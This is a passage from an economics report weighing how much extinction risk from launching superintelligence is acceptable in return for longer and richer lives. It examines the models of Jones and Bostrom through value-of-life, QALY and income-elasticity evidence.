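| 10% | $24,000 | $15,000 | $80,000 |
| 50% | $120,000 | $30,000 | No amount is enough |

All entries were calculated for this report. For the risks that VSL studies cover, the three columns agree. At a 10 percent risk, the compensation is more than five times the payment. Above a risk of one in seven, no amount of money is enough, because unlimited wealth would raise the utility of a year only from 6 to 7. With log utility, some amount is always enough, but for a 50 percent risk it would have to raise consumption about 400-fold.

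*Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* argues against looking for a single VSL, especially if how much people would give up for safety depends on how much the risk changes. The table supports that argument for large risks. People who agree to a risky launch of superintelligence accept danger in return for a benefit, so the last column applies to them. But AI might give them extra years of life as well as money, and studies of small risks can't show whether each extra year is worth less than the one before, as each extra dollar is.

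### Longer life on a fixed budget

People who live longer also have to pay for more years of consumption. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, worked out that for someone who knows when they will die and lives on fixed savings, a slightly later death is worth the money value of their final year's utility, minus that year's consumption, discounted to the present. With Jones's figures, that is $250,000 − $40,000 = $210,000 before discounting. Someone who still earns $40,000 in the added year gets the full $250,000, because their earnings cover that year's consumption.

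Savings that have to last longer leave less for each year, so people trade length of life against comfort. Someone with $1.6 million and no interest or wages could spend $40,000 a year for 40 years. Under the same utility formula, the best length of life for that person is 140 years, on about $11,400 a year, because any further year would reduce the value of the others by more than it added (own calculation). Very long lives are therefore worth having only if people have a continuing income. In Jones's model, they have that income for as long as they live. In Bostrom's basic model, a year counts the same however much people have to live on.

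Rosen's formula also implies that people will pay more for an extra year at the end of life as the end gets closer. At 3 percent interest, someone with 40 years left would pay only about 30 percent of what they would pay for the same year just before dying (own calculation). Rosen argues that a young person can therefore rationally take a risk that shortens their life, even if they expect to regret it in old age. In a life of 1,400 years, the 800th year may be worth almost nothing to the person choosing today but a great deal to the same person at 799, and the theory doesn't determine which valuation a government should use.

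*The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel 2005) applied this approach to actual death rates. It estimates that the roughly 30-year rise in American life expectancy during the twentieth century was worth over $1.2 million per person to the population at the end of the century. That is about $40,000 for each year gained (own calculation), far below Jones's $250,000. But the two figures measure different things, because much of the gain came from saving infants and children, which is worth little to adults who have already survived childhood, and because Murphy and Topel discount later years.

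They also estimate that a permanent 1 percent cut in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to present and future Americans, and a complete cure about $50 trillion, a hundred times as much. This proportional increase is plausible here because a cure would add only about three years to the average life.

Murphy and Topel find that each gain in longevity makes the next one more valuable because people have more years left to protect. Someone saved from heart disease lives long enough to benefit from progress against cancer, and the fall in mortality since 1970 raised the value of further progress by about 18 percent. But apart from discounting, their formula doesn't reduce a year's value for coming late in a long life, so it can't show whether people value late years less.

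### Double or nothing

If every year counts equally, someone with 40 years left should accept a coin flip that brings 80 years plus a small bonus on heads and immediate death on tails. Bostrom thinks people may refuse even if the bonus is an extra year of life or $10,000.

To allow for this, he adds a lifespan curvature (η), which sets how fast the benefit of extra years falls as life gets longer. The value of living L years is

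L^(1−η) / (1 − η)

At η = 0, every year counts equally. Bostrom's main value for η is 0.26, which makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years instead of 35 times. The coin flip is then as good as living 31 years for certain, and the person would accept it only if heads gave at least about 102 years (own calculations).

With this curvature, the risk cutoff in Bostrom's now-or-never choice becomes

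1 − (40/1,400)^(1−η)

At η = 0.26 this is 1 − 0.072, or about 93 percent, compared with 97 percent when every year counts equally.

| Lifespan curvature (η) | Cutoff for 60 years instead of 40 | Cutoff for 1,400 years instead of 40 | Chance of success needed to bet one's life on doubling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 97% | 50% |
| 0.15 (Bostrom's low value) | 29% | 95% | 55% |
| 0.26 (Bostrom's main value) | 26% | 93% | 60% |
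| 0.35 (Bostrom's high value) | 23% | 90% | 64% |
| 0.805 | 8% | 50% | 87% |

Within the range of η that Bostrom uses, curvature hardly affects the cutoff for a very long life. η would have to be about 0.81 to bring the cutoff down to 50 percent. Someone with that curvature would refuse to take a 15 percent risk of immediate death for the chance to live 80 years instead of 40, which doesn't seem eccentric. As η approaches 1, the cutoff falls to zero, because on this curve death becomes infinitely bad. These are my own calculations, except for Bostrom's values of η.

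Curvature of 0.26 has a moderate effect on when to launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, it lengthens the best wait before launch from 9.4 years to between 11 and 12 years (own calculation, without discounting).

The table treats both lifespans as certain. If both instead followed a constant mortality hazard, uncertainty about the date of death would lower their values by the same proportion and leave the comparison unchanged. Real lifespans vary less than a constant hazard implies. *The Cost of Uncertain Life Span* (Edwards, 2008) puts the standard deviation of American adult lifespans at about 15 years and calculates that reducing it by one year is worth as much as adding about half a year to the average. With a constant hazard, the standard deviation equals the average, so a life averaging 1,400 years would have a standard deviation of 1,400 years. At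 Edwards's rate, that would be as good as an average of about 700 years with today's standard deviation. If every year counted equally, the cutoff would still be 94 percent (own calculation), though this applies his estimate to lives far longer than those it describes.

### Where the 0.26 comes from

Bostrom relies on health economists' estimates of how the value of a life grows with its length. Their studies typically find that value rises with the number of years raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, and η is 1 minus that power. *The Validity of QALYs Under Non-Expected Utility*, a study by Bleichrodt and Pinto that he cites, found an average power of 0.74 for years in good health, which matches his η of 0.26.

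In their first experiment, Bleichrodt and Pinto interviewed 51 economics students in Barcelona. The students imagined having one of two equally likely diseases and compared two treatments. One treatment gave 55 years of life with the first disease and none with the second. The other gave 45 years with the first disease, and the students said how many years it would have to give with the second for the two treatments to be equally good. The median answer was 2.3 years. The interviewers then replaced the "none" with each student's answer and repeated the question, asking it six times in all.

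The median answers were 2.3, 5.1, 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6 years. Each step makes up for the same loss of ten years, so each should be worth the same to the student. The first step is 2.3 years and the last is 5.3, so the years in the last step were worth less than half as much as those in the first. About 59 percent of the students valued later years less, 27 percent valued all years about equally, and 2 percent valued later years more. In a second experiment, 32 other students answered similar questions about living with back pain or migraine, with similar results. The longest median answer in either experiment was 25.3 years, so applying the curve to 1,400 years extrapolates to about 55 times that length.

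The method avoids a problem with simpler gambles. Bleichrodt and Pinto cite a study of men with testicular cancer in which the median patient was indifferent between living four years for certain and a coin flip between ten years and death. If he treated the 50 percent chance as 50 percent, his answer implies an η of 0.24 (own calculation), close to Bostrom's. But the same answer fits someone who values every year equally and treats a 50 percent chance as if it were 40 percent. The students' answers still show curvature, and they don't depend on how the students weigh probabilities.

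The students' answers may also reflect impatience. Bleichrodt and Pinto note that people could value later years less because they already have many years or because those years are further away. Bostrom applies his curvature to years he has already discounted for time, so his model may count the same impatience twice, which would make it more cautious than the students' answers justify. In his main version, which also makes life after the launch twice as good, superintelligence raises a person's total from about 18 discounted quality-adjusted years to 65. The now-or-never cutoff is 61 percent with curvature and 72 percent without it (own calculations).

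A larger problem is that the data don't settle the shape of the curve. Bleichrodt and Pinto also fitted an exponential curve, which puts a ceiling on the value of life, and found no significant difference in fit between it and the power curve. With their average estimates for good health, 11.3 years are worth 60 percent as much as 22.6 years on the power curve and 63 percent as much on the exponential one. The curves differ much more for very long lives. On the exponential curve, 40 years already provide 84 percent of the maximum value, so the now-or-never cutoff for 1,400 years is 16 percent instead of 93 percent (own calculations, scaling both curves to the median of 22.6 years). The same students' answers are therefore consistent with either a very high cutoff or a fairly low one, depending on the formula chosen.

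Bostrom also tries an exponential curve and reports broadly similar launch dates. But he sets its curvature to match the power curve at 65 discounted quality-adjusted years, which makes it much flatter than the students' curve. His rate is 0.004 per discounted quality-adjusted year, compared with their 0.046 per year. The students' rate may partly reflect impatience, which Bostrom accounts for separately, but subtracting his 3 percent discount rate would still leave about 0.016. His check therefore doesn't test the steeper curve that fits the students' answers. He has some reason to prefer the power curve, since it predicted choices best overall in a 2006 study he cites, but those choices were about ordinary lifespans, so they are a weak test of the formula for much longer ones.

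The power curve also implies that someone who would give up one year in ten for better health would give up 140 years in 1,400. Researchers can test whether people trade years in constant proportions like this, and Attema and Brouwer (2010), in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO*, describe the evidence as mixed. They take this as a sign that neither the power curve nor the straight line represents people's preferences.

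A survey could distinguish between the two curves by asking what risk of death people would accept for 200 healthy years instead of 40. The power curve predicts up to 70 percent and the exponential curve 16 percent (own calculations). To apply to AI, the survey would also have to specify whether the respondent would die alone or with everyone else. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000, which is far below both predictions. If he is right, most people either have much stronger curvature than the students or care about more than their own lifespan.

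### Is a life complete at seventy?

Some people think that dying at 40 is a misfortune, but that someone who reaches about 70 has had a complete life and gains little from more years. Bostrom compares a life, on this view, to a cup that holds only so much. He distinguishes this from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which says that everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would become 500 years, but on the first view a life would still be complete at about 70.

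A strict version of the view, in which years after age 70 count for nothing, would nearly eliminate the case for taking risks to live longer. On the mortality curve for Americans used earlier, a 40-year-old can already expect to live 28.2 of the 30 years before age 70, so the now-or-never cutoff for that person would be about 5 percent. But the cutoff would be 35 percent if each later year counted for even a hundredth of an earlier one, and 82 percent if each counted for a tenth (own calculations). The strict version also implies that a healthy 75-year-old loses nothing by dying tomorrow, which few people would accept.

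Bostrom replies that the view confuses age with frailty. Old age now tends to bring illness, pain, loneliness and loss of independence, so it is no surprise that many people don't want much more of it. He sees no reason why years after the seventieth should lose their value if superintelligence restored people's health and their friends and families lived on with them.

He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health. The people making decisions on their behalf underestimated how reluctant they were to lose time, and patients still alive a year later would give up even less. This is good evidence against a cutoff at seventy, especially since the patients were ill. But the study concerns one year at the end of an ordinary life, and people who want that year may not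 strongly want to live for centuries.

Even people in good health might think their lives complete after eighty years if they had already done what they most wanted to do, such as raising children or mastering a trade, and expected later centuries mostly to repeat it. Others may doubt that they have much at stake in a future self who, 900 years from now, remembers little of their present life. These reasons suggest that the value of extra years declines gradually, as on the exponential curve, rather than stopping at seventy. Bostrom's picture of a richer world with many new possibilities partly answers the worry about repetition, but not the one about memory.

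The reply also doesn't settle who should have priority. Someone could think that a healthy year at 90 is as good as one at 30 and still want to secure seventy years for everyone before taking risks to extend anyone's life by centuries. That view favors waiting, because the young would have the most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom prefers to compare people's total lifespans. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive the only dose of a treatment, and thinks that the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it. He estimates that, if medicine keeps improving at its recent pace, people now around 80 have the shortest total life expectancy in rich countries, since the young will benefit from decades of progress. Giving priority to people with shorter total lives would then favor launching earlier.

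## How should added years be adjusted for health and quality of life?

Neither Jones's formula nor Bostrom's basic model distinguishes a year of good health from a year of severe pain. Health economists make this distinction with quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which weight each year by health, and Bostrom adds similar weights to his rule.

### How people put a number on health

In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state of health, such as chronic back pain, and asks how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in that state. Someone who answers eight gives the state a weight of 0.8. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living in the state for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills at once. If they would accept up to a 20 percent risk of death, the weight is again 0.8.

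The standard gamble closely resembles Bostrom's now-or-never choice, since both involve the risk of death people would accept for a better life. The standard gamble and the time trade-off often produce different weights. People who are more averse to risking their lives give higher weights in the standard gamble, while answers to the time trade-off also depend on how much people care about later years.

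Researchers can't interview every patient this way, so they use questionnaires. The most common, the EQ-5D, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. With five possible answers to each question, it describes 3,125 states of health. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues asked a representative sample of British adults to value 102 of these states by time trade-off, then estimated the rest with a statistical model. The weights run from 1 to −0.567, with death at 0, so the public considers some states worse than death.

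*EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied these weights to the answers of 7,169 adults and found an average of 0.891. With the method that English drug appraisals used until August 2026, the same answers average 0.833. The survey covers only private households, so an average that included care homes would probably be lower.

Physical health gets worse with age. In *General population norms for the EQ-5D-3 L in Norway*, a survey of about 2,100 people, 96 percent of those aged 19 to 30 had no problems with mobility, compared with 65 percent of those over 70. The share without pain fell from 77 to 39 percent. Anxiety and depression were less common in the oldest group, where 81 percent had neither, compared with 75 percent of the youngest. *Population norms for the EQ-5D-3L*, which covers 20 countries, also finds that health generally declines with age.

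These losses add up over a lifetime. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* cites an English study in which life expectancy at birth was 79.7 years for men and 83.3 for women. Adjusting for health lowered both figures to just over 68, so the women's advantage almost disappeared.

### Twenty more years, in better or worse health

With quality weights, Bostrom's rule favors launching superintelligence now over never launching it if the risk of extinction is below

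1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after the launch. As before, m₀ and m₁ are the mortality hazards. If quality stays the same, the cutoff for living 60 more years instead of 40 is still 33 percent.

If people spend the 20 added years in poor health, at half the quality of the first 40, those years are worth 10 good ones, and the cutoff falls to 1 − 40/50, or 20 percent (own calculation). If all life after the launch is twice as good, 60 years are worth 120 at today's quality, and the cutoff rises to 1 − 40/120, or 67 percent. Much of that increase comes from improving the 40 years people would have lived anyway. Doubling the quality of those years, without adding any, would justify a 50 percent risk (own calculation).

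| Life after the launch | Cutoff for 60 years instead of 40 | Cutoff for 1,400 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Added years half as good | 20% | 94.4% |
| Same quality | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| All years twice as good | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| All years ten times as good | 93.3% | 99.7% |

The first row is this report's calculation, and the others are Bostrom's.

Quality of life after the launch hardly affects the choice in the right-hand column because the 40 years people keep by refusing the launch are less than 3 percent of 1,400. It also has little effect on the best launch date. When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, doubling the quality of life after the launch shortens the best wait only from 9.4 to 9.2 years. Even infinitely good years would shorten it only to 9.1 (own calculations), because people still have to survive both the wait and the launch.

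This holds only if distant years are not discounted. At Bostrom's 3 percent discount rate, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, compared with 18 without superintelligence. At that rate, doubling quality of life shortens the best wait from 11.3 to 6.7 years.

Health also matters in Jones's model, where the assumed gain in lifespan is much smaller. At γ = 2, with 10 percent growth and halved mortality, his cutoff is 29 percent. If AI also raised everyone from the English average health weight of 0.891 to full health, the cutoff would be 37 percent (1 − 0.891 × 325/458). If instead every year after adoption were worth a quarter less because people were sicker, the cutoff would be only 5 percent. Both adjusted cutoffs are own calculations that multiply the utility of a year by the health weight.

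### Does medicine add healthy years or sick ones?

A drug that keeps patients alive for five more years at a weight of 0.5 adds 2.5 QALYs. A drug that adds no years but postpones the illness by five also adds 2.5 QALYs, because it turns five years at 0.5 into five at 1. In a model that counts life-years, the first drug adds five years and the second adds none.

Researchers have long disagreed about how longer survival affects ill health. Hay, Nam and colleagues (2026) describe three hypotheses in *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap and contributing diseases*. Gruenberg warned that better survival would mean more years of disease. Fries predicted that prevention would limit illness to a shorter period at the end of life, and Manton expected chronic illness to become more common but less disabling.

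Their own estimates mostly support Gruenberg. They compare life expectancy with healthy life expectancy, which counts a year of illness as only part of a year. Between 1990 and 2023, global life expectancy at birth rose from 64.6 to 73.8 years and healthy life expectancy from 55.9 to 63.1. The gap grew from 8.8 to 10.7 years, and it grew in 203 of 204 countries and territories. The 2023 gap is uncertain, with a range of 8.2 to 13.7 years.

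*Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States* found a similar trend in WHO data, with the global gap between lifespan and healthspan growing from 8.5 years in 2000 to 9.6 in 2019. The United States had the largest gap, at 12.4 years, and Lesotho the smallest, at 6.5. People in countries like Lesotho often die before they reach the ages at which chronic illness is common, so a small gap is not a sign of good health.

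Even so, most of the added time was healthy. Life expectancy rose by 9.2 years and healthy life expectancy by 7.2, so people gained 0.78 healthy years for each added year of life. If AI added 20 years of that quality to 40 years of today's average quality, Bostrom's cutoff would be 31 percent, slightly below the 33 percent that applies if all the years are of equal quality (own calculation: 1 − 34.2/49.9). But some of the past gains came from saving children, whose extra years are mostly healthy. Years added after 80 would probably be less healthy unless medicine slowed aging.

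Most ill health comes from different conditions than most deaths do. Hay and colleagues attribute 57 percent of the gap between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy to a few groups of conditions, including low back pain, depression, anxiety, hearing loss and falls. The gap widened throughout adult life, so frailty in the last years cannot explain all of it. An AI that cured cancer and heart disease would leave most of these problems in place. An AI that cured only the problems that don't kill would not raise life expectancy. But if years are weighted by health, bringing everyone to full health could justify a risk of up to 14.5 percent under Bostrom's rule, because people now lose that share of their lives to poor health (own calculation: 1 − 63.1/73.8). Jones's formula and Bostrom's unweighted rule leave out this benefit.

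### Can a year be worth more than full health?

The QALY scale stops at 1, which represents full health. For the average English adult, moving from 0.891 to 1 makes a year 1.12 times as good, which would raise the cutoff for 60 years from 33 to 41 percent (own calculation). Making a year twice as good would require a weight of 1.78. Bostrom calls his totals QALYs, but a weight above 1 must also reflect other things that make life better, such as wealth, freedom, friendship or purpose.

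The rule uses only the ratio of the two weights, so one could still apply it by giving life after the launch a weight of 1 and life today a weight of 0.5. But the surveys behind QALYs would not support the 0.5, because they compare today's health with full health, not with life in a transformed world.

A time trade-off could test the assumption that life in such a world would be twice as good by asking people whether they would give up half their remaining years to live the other half there. Anyone who refuses doesn't think it would be twice as good. The elderly hospital patients in the study Bostrom cites would probably be reluctant to make that trade. Most would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health, which implies that excellent health would make their lives at most 1.09 times as good (own calculation: 12/11).

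Greater wealth doesn't easily make a year of life twice as good either. In Jones's formula at γ = 2, unlimited consumption makes a year at most 1.17 times as good. Adding full health raises this to 1.31 times, which gives a cutoff of 49 percent for 60 years. With log utility, consumption would have to rise about 400-fold to make a year twice as good (own calculations). Bostrom's doubling is therefore a large assumption about how good life could become, and evidence on health can support only a small part of it.

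### The disability objection

Suppose a treatment gives ten more years to two people, one in full health and one with a disability that the treatment doesn't affect. If each year with the disability has a quality weight of 0.6, the treatment adds 10 QALYs for the first person and 6 for the second. A health service that maximized QALYs would therefore save the first person if it could save only one. Critics object that this penalizes disabled people twice, first by the disability and then by a lower claim to treatment. They add that the weights come mostly from members of the public imagining a condition, while people who live with it often rate their lives higher.

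In Bostrom's rule, a low weight can instead raise the cutoff for acceptable risk. If superintelligence adds 20 years and leaves the disability as it is, the weight cancels out and both people have a cutoff of 33 percent. If it also cures the disability, the second person's cutoff rises to 60 percent. But if that person would rate their present life at 0.9, the cutoff should be only 40 percent (own calculations). Bostrom argues that people whose quality of life is poor could rationally accept more risk. This holds for people who judge their own lives to be poor, but a model that uses the public's weights may greatly overstate how much risk disabled people want to take.

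US law restricts the use of quality-of-life weights in health care. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the public insurance program for older and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers or pays. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bars Medicare's drug-price negotiators from treating longer life for elderly, disabled or terminally ill people as less valuable. In 2024 HHS issued a rule against denying or limiting care based on measures that discount the value of extending a disabled person's life. These limits concern access to care and don't stop agencies from using QALYs to analyze regulations, as HHS does.

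The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American nonprofit that assesses drug prices, reports an equal-value measure alongside the QALY. This measure gives each added year the same weight for every patient and still counts better health during the years patients would have lived anyway. In the example of 20 added years at half quality, it restores the cutoff to 33 percent. However, it gives those 20 years the same value as 20 healthy ones, so it doesn't account for whether a treatment prolongs illness.

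Defenders of QALYs reply that a weight describes a state of health, not a person's worth, and that if a year with a painful condition already counted as 1, relieving the pain would add nothing. This is a good reason to use weights when comparing treatments for the same patient, but it doesn't justify using them to decide whose life to save. In a cost-benefit model of AI, modelers can keep these uses separate by setting each person's present life at 1 and weighting only the changes AI would bring. Nobody's death would then count for less because of a disability, and a cure would still count as a benefit.

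### What England pays for a QALY

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the public health service on which treatments to fund. Its standard threshold is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained, up from £20,000 to £30,000 before April 2026. The new range applies only to medicines and technologies in NICE's technology appraisals. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, the range is £100,000 to £300,000.

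The weights changed in the same year. Writing for the drug industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that treatments that lengthen life tend to look more cost-effective under the new weights, while treatments that only improve its quality tend to look less cost-effective.

NICE's threshold is far below the American value of a QALY. At $1.30 to the pound, £35,000 is about $46,000, one-sixteenth of the $726,000 that HHS uses at a 3 percent discount rate (own calculation). The two figures measure different things, since the HHS figure comes from a VSL and NICE's threshold limits what a tax-funded health service pays for new treatments. NICE says it is right for the government to decide how much to spend. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that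 the threshold had not formally risen since NICE's creation in 1999.

Using such a threshold as the value of a life-year would therefore be a mistake, and it would substantially change the results of Jones's model. If a year of life were valued at $46,000 and annual consumption stayed at his $40,000, v(c) would be about 1.1 instead of 6. At γ = 2, the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth without health gains would rise from 4.9 to about 17 percent (own calculation).

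## How fast does the value of life rise with income?

Jones values a year of life at six times annual consumption for Americans today. For the much richer people in his model, the value depends on the consumption curvature, γ, which determines how fast the value of life rises with income. Economists have measured that rate, so their estimates can be used to check the choice of γ.

### The elasticity inside Jones's formula

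In Jones's formula, the money value of a year of life is u(c) / u′(c). When consumption rises by 1 percent, both parts change:

- An extra dollar matters less. Its utility, u′(c), falls by γ percent, so a person will give up γ percent more dollars for the same safety.
- The year itself gets better. Its utility, u(c), rises by 1/v(c) percent.

Adding the two effects gives the formula behind Lashkari's criticism of Jones:

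income elasticity = γ + 1/v(c)

The VSL has the same elasticity if consumption rises in proportion to income and v(c) is about the same in every remaining year. When v(c) is 6, the second term is 0.17, so the elasticity is 1.17 for γ = 1, 2.17 for γ = 2 and 3.17 for γ = 3 (own calculations). Most of it comes from γ, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. Courard-Hauri and Lauer, in *Taking "All Men Are Created Equal" Seriously*, likewise attribute the gap between rich and poor people's VSLs to differences in the value of extra money.

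If the elasticity is above 1, the value of life rises faster than consumption, so v(c) grows. If it is exactly 1, a year of life stays worth six years of consumption however rich people become. If it is below 1, a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption as people get richer.

Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) that richer societies put more weight on survival. As people get richer, more consumption in the same year adds less and less, while another year of life stays valuable, so health takes a growing share of spending. This result requires an elasticity γ above 1 in the formula used here. At γ = 2, doubling American consumption would raise v(c) from 6 to 13 (own calculation: 7 × 2 − 1).

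In Jones's simpler model, this rise eventually leads society to turn the AI off. If the elasticity were exactly 1, v(c) would stay at 6. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, society would then never turn the AI off, even though extinction would become almost certain in the long run.

### What wage studies find

In 2003, Viscusi and Aldy reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and found an income elasticity of about 0.5 to 0.6. US agencies long used similar figures. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) reports central values of 0.40 at the EPA and 0.55 at the Department of Transportation, well below the 1.0 that HHS uses now.

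Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, separated the United States from other countries. They collected 953 estimates from 68 studies of wages and job risks, 763 of them American and the rest from 13 other countries. They related the logarithm of each VSL to the logarithm of workers' average income, with a separate constant for each study, and adjusted for publication bias because researchers and journals tend to leave out low or negative results.

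The income elasticity of the value of life was 0.52 in the United States and 1.10 elsewhere. The wider of the two 95 percent confidence intervals for each estimate runs from 0.06 to 0.97 for the United States and from 0.81 to 1.39 for other countries. Both exclude 2.17, the elasticity that γ = 2 implies.

The foreign evidence is thin, however. India and Pakistan are the only poor countries in the sample. The foreign studies also report a higher average VSL than the American ones, $15.6 million compared with $13.0 million, although their workers earned less. Viscusi and Masterman attribute this to researchers abroad who treat American values as a benchmark for what is publishable. Because each study has its own constant, the 1.10 comes from income differences among samples within the same study rather than from a direct comparison of rich and poor countries.

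They nevertheless use the elasticity to estimate VSLs around the world by benefit transfer, which adjusts one country's VSL for another's income. They multiply the US VSL of $9.6 million by the ratio of the other country's income per head to that of the United States ($55,980 in 2015), raised to the power of the elasticity.

| Country group | Average income per head | VSL, elasticity 0.52 | VSL, elasticity 1.0 | VSL, elasticity 2.0 | VSL, Jones's formula, γ = 1 | VSL, Jones's formula, γ = 2 |
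|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | $621 | $931,000 | $107,000 | $1,000 | $27,000 | Below zero |
| Lower-middle income | $2,441 | $1.9 million | $420,000 | $18,000 | $201,000 | Below zero |
| Upper-middle income | $7,146 | $3.3 million | $1.2 million | $157,000 | $808,000 | Below zero |
| High income | $37,173 | $7.8 million | $6.4 million | $4.2 million | $6.0 million | $3.9 million |

Viscusi and Masterman prefer an elasticity of 1.0. The last two columns are this report's calculations using the formula $9.6 million × c × v(c) / 6, where c is income relative to the United States.

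At γ = 2, the formula rates any life on less than a seventh of American consumption as worse than death. Adjusting for lower local prices would lift some countries above that line, but the result is absurd for the rest. Jones notes, following Rosen, that v(c) should perhaps not fall below 1, since people would surely value a year of life at no less than the consumption it lets them have. At γ = 2, it falls below 1 when consumption is under about $11,400 a year (own calculation: $40,000 × 2/7). This doesn't directly affect Jones's cutoffs, because he applies the formula to Americans whose consumption only rises. But it suggests that γ = 2 poorly describes how the value of life varies over a wide range of incomes.

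No single elasticity works well for very poor people. Hammitt and Robinson consider someone who earns $1,900 a year, about the average income in sub-Saharan Africa in 2007. At an elasticity of 0.5, that person would pay 7 percent of a year's income to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which is hard to believe if they struggle to buy food. At an elasticity of 2.0, the VSL is $10,700, less than six years' income. They recommend that analysts never set a VSL below a person's expected future income or consumption.

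Several studies suggest that the elasticity falls as people get richer. When Viscusi and Masterman sorted their estimates by the size of the VSL, the elasticity fell from 2.58 near the bottom to 0.35 near the top. This is indirect evidence, because a low VSL doesn't always mean a low income. Hammitt and Robinson describe a more direct test by Kniesner and colleagues, who found an elasticity of 2.24 for American workers near the bottom of the wage distribution and 1.23 near the top, with an average of 1.44.

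### Newer reviews and changes over time

The OECD's 2025 review covers surveys as well as wage studies. Its chapter *Potential VSL adjustment factors* uses 3,870 estimates and finds an income elasticity of about 1.0 to 1.1 in its main models. The elasticity estimates are higher for low- and middle-income countries, at 1.16 to 2.14. Those for high-income countries range from −0.6 to 1.5, which is too wide to be of much use.

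The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises analysts to use an income elasticity of 1.0 and to test 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones. Factors other than income also affect the VSL, since the OECD's recommended values are almost the same for the European Union ($8.4 million) and the United States ($8.5 million), although Americans have considerably higher incomes. Direct evidence from poor countries is scarce. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) offers interim values until the World Health Organization updates its methods, and lists its reliance on extrapolation as a limitation.

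Studies that follow one country over time find higher elasticities. Costa and Kahn, in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, estimated the value of life in the United States at ten-year intervals and found an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7 with respect to national income per head.

A study of Taiwan that Hammitt and Robinson cite estimated that the income elasticity of the value of life was 2.0 to 3.0 for 1982 to 1997, when income per head grew about 2.5-fold. At those elasticities, the value of life would have risen about 6- to 16-fold (2.5² to 2.5³, own calculation). These are the only estimates of this kind that clearly support a γ of 2 or more, and they come from one fast-growing economy.

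### Kaplow's puzzle

In standard models, γ also measures how much people dislike financial risk. Suppose a coin flip decides whether someone consumes $20,000 or $80,000 a year. The flip is as good as a certain $32,000 at γ = 2, and a certain $40,000 with log utility. At γ = 0.35, the value that matches the American wage studies when v(c) is 6, it is as good as about $46,500, close to the average of $50,000 (own calculations). Few economists believe that people care so little about financial risk.

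Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, pointed out that estimates of risk aversion conflict with estimates of the income elasticity of the VSL. Studies of financial markets put risk aversion above 1 and often much higher, while studies of labor and product markets put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.6. The elasticity should be at least as high as risk aversion, because it equals risk aversion plus 1/v(c), which is always positive when life is better than death. This holds for any utility function of consumption that sets death at zero, not just Jones's, if people maximize expected utility.

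### What happens to the acceptable risk

Jones's results depend heavily on which measured elasticity is used. The table shows what his formula gives for each one, using the γ that matches that elasticity when v(c) is 6 and keeping his other inputs.

| Income elasticity | Source | γ | Cutoff, 10% growth only | Cutoff, 10% growth and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | Viscusi and Masterman, United States | 0.35 | Any risk | Any risk |
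| 1.0 | OECD recommendation | 0.83 | 80% | Any risk |
| 1.10 | Viscusi and Masterman, other countries | 0.93 | 48% | 71% |
| 1.18 | Jones, close to log utility | 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 1.44 | Kniesner and colleagues, average | 1.27 | 16% | 39% |
| 1.6 | Costa and Kahn, midpoint | 1.43 | 12% | 35% |
| 2.17 | Jones, γ = 2 | 2 | 5% | 29% |

The cutoffs for γ = 1.01 and γ = 2 are Jones's, and the rest are this report's calculations. "Any risk" means any risk short of certain extinction.

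A γ near 1 fits the measured elasticities better than a γ of 2, but with halved mortality it raises the cutoff from 29 to 57 percent. The change is larger when the health gains are modest. If AI made life only a tenth longer, as in the earlier example based on real death rates, the cutoff would rise from 9 percent at γ = 2 to about 41 percent at γ = 1 (log utility; own calculation).

If the elasticity is exactly 1.0, the constant ū is zero and the utility of a year grows a sixth as fast as consumption, by 0.33 percent a year without AI and 1.67 percent with it. After discounting at 2 percent, total welfare is 6 / (0.02 − 0.0033) = 360 without AI and 6 / (0.02 − 0.0167) = 1,800 with it, so the cutoff is 80 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the discount rate falls to 1.5 percent, which is below the 1.67 percent growth rate of utility, so total welfare becomes infinite.

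That infinite result depends on growth of 10 percent a year continuing forever. It is a reason to distrust the formula over such long periods, and it does not justify accepting an 80 percent risk of extinction.

### Can the conflict be resolved?

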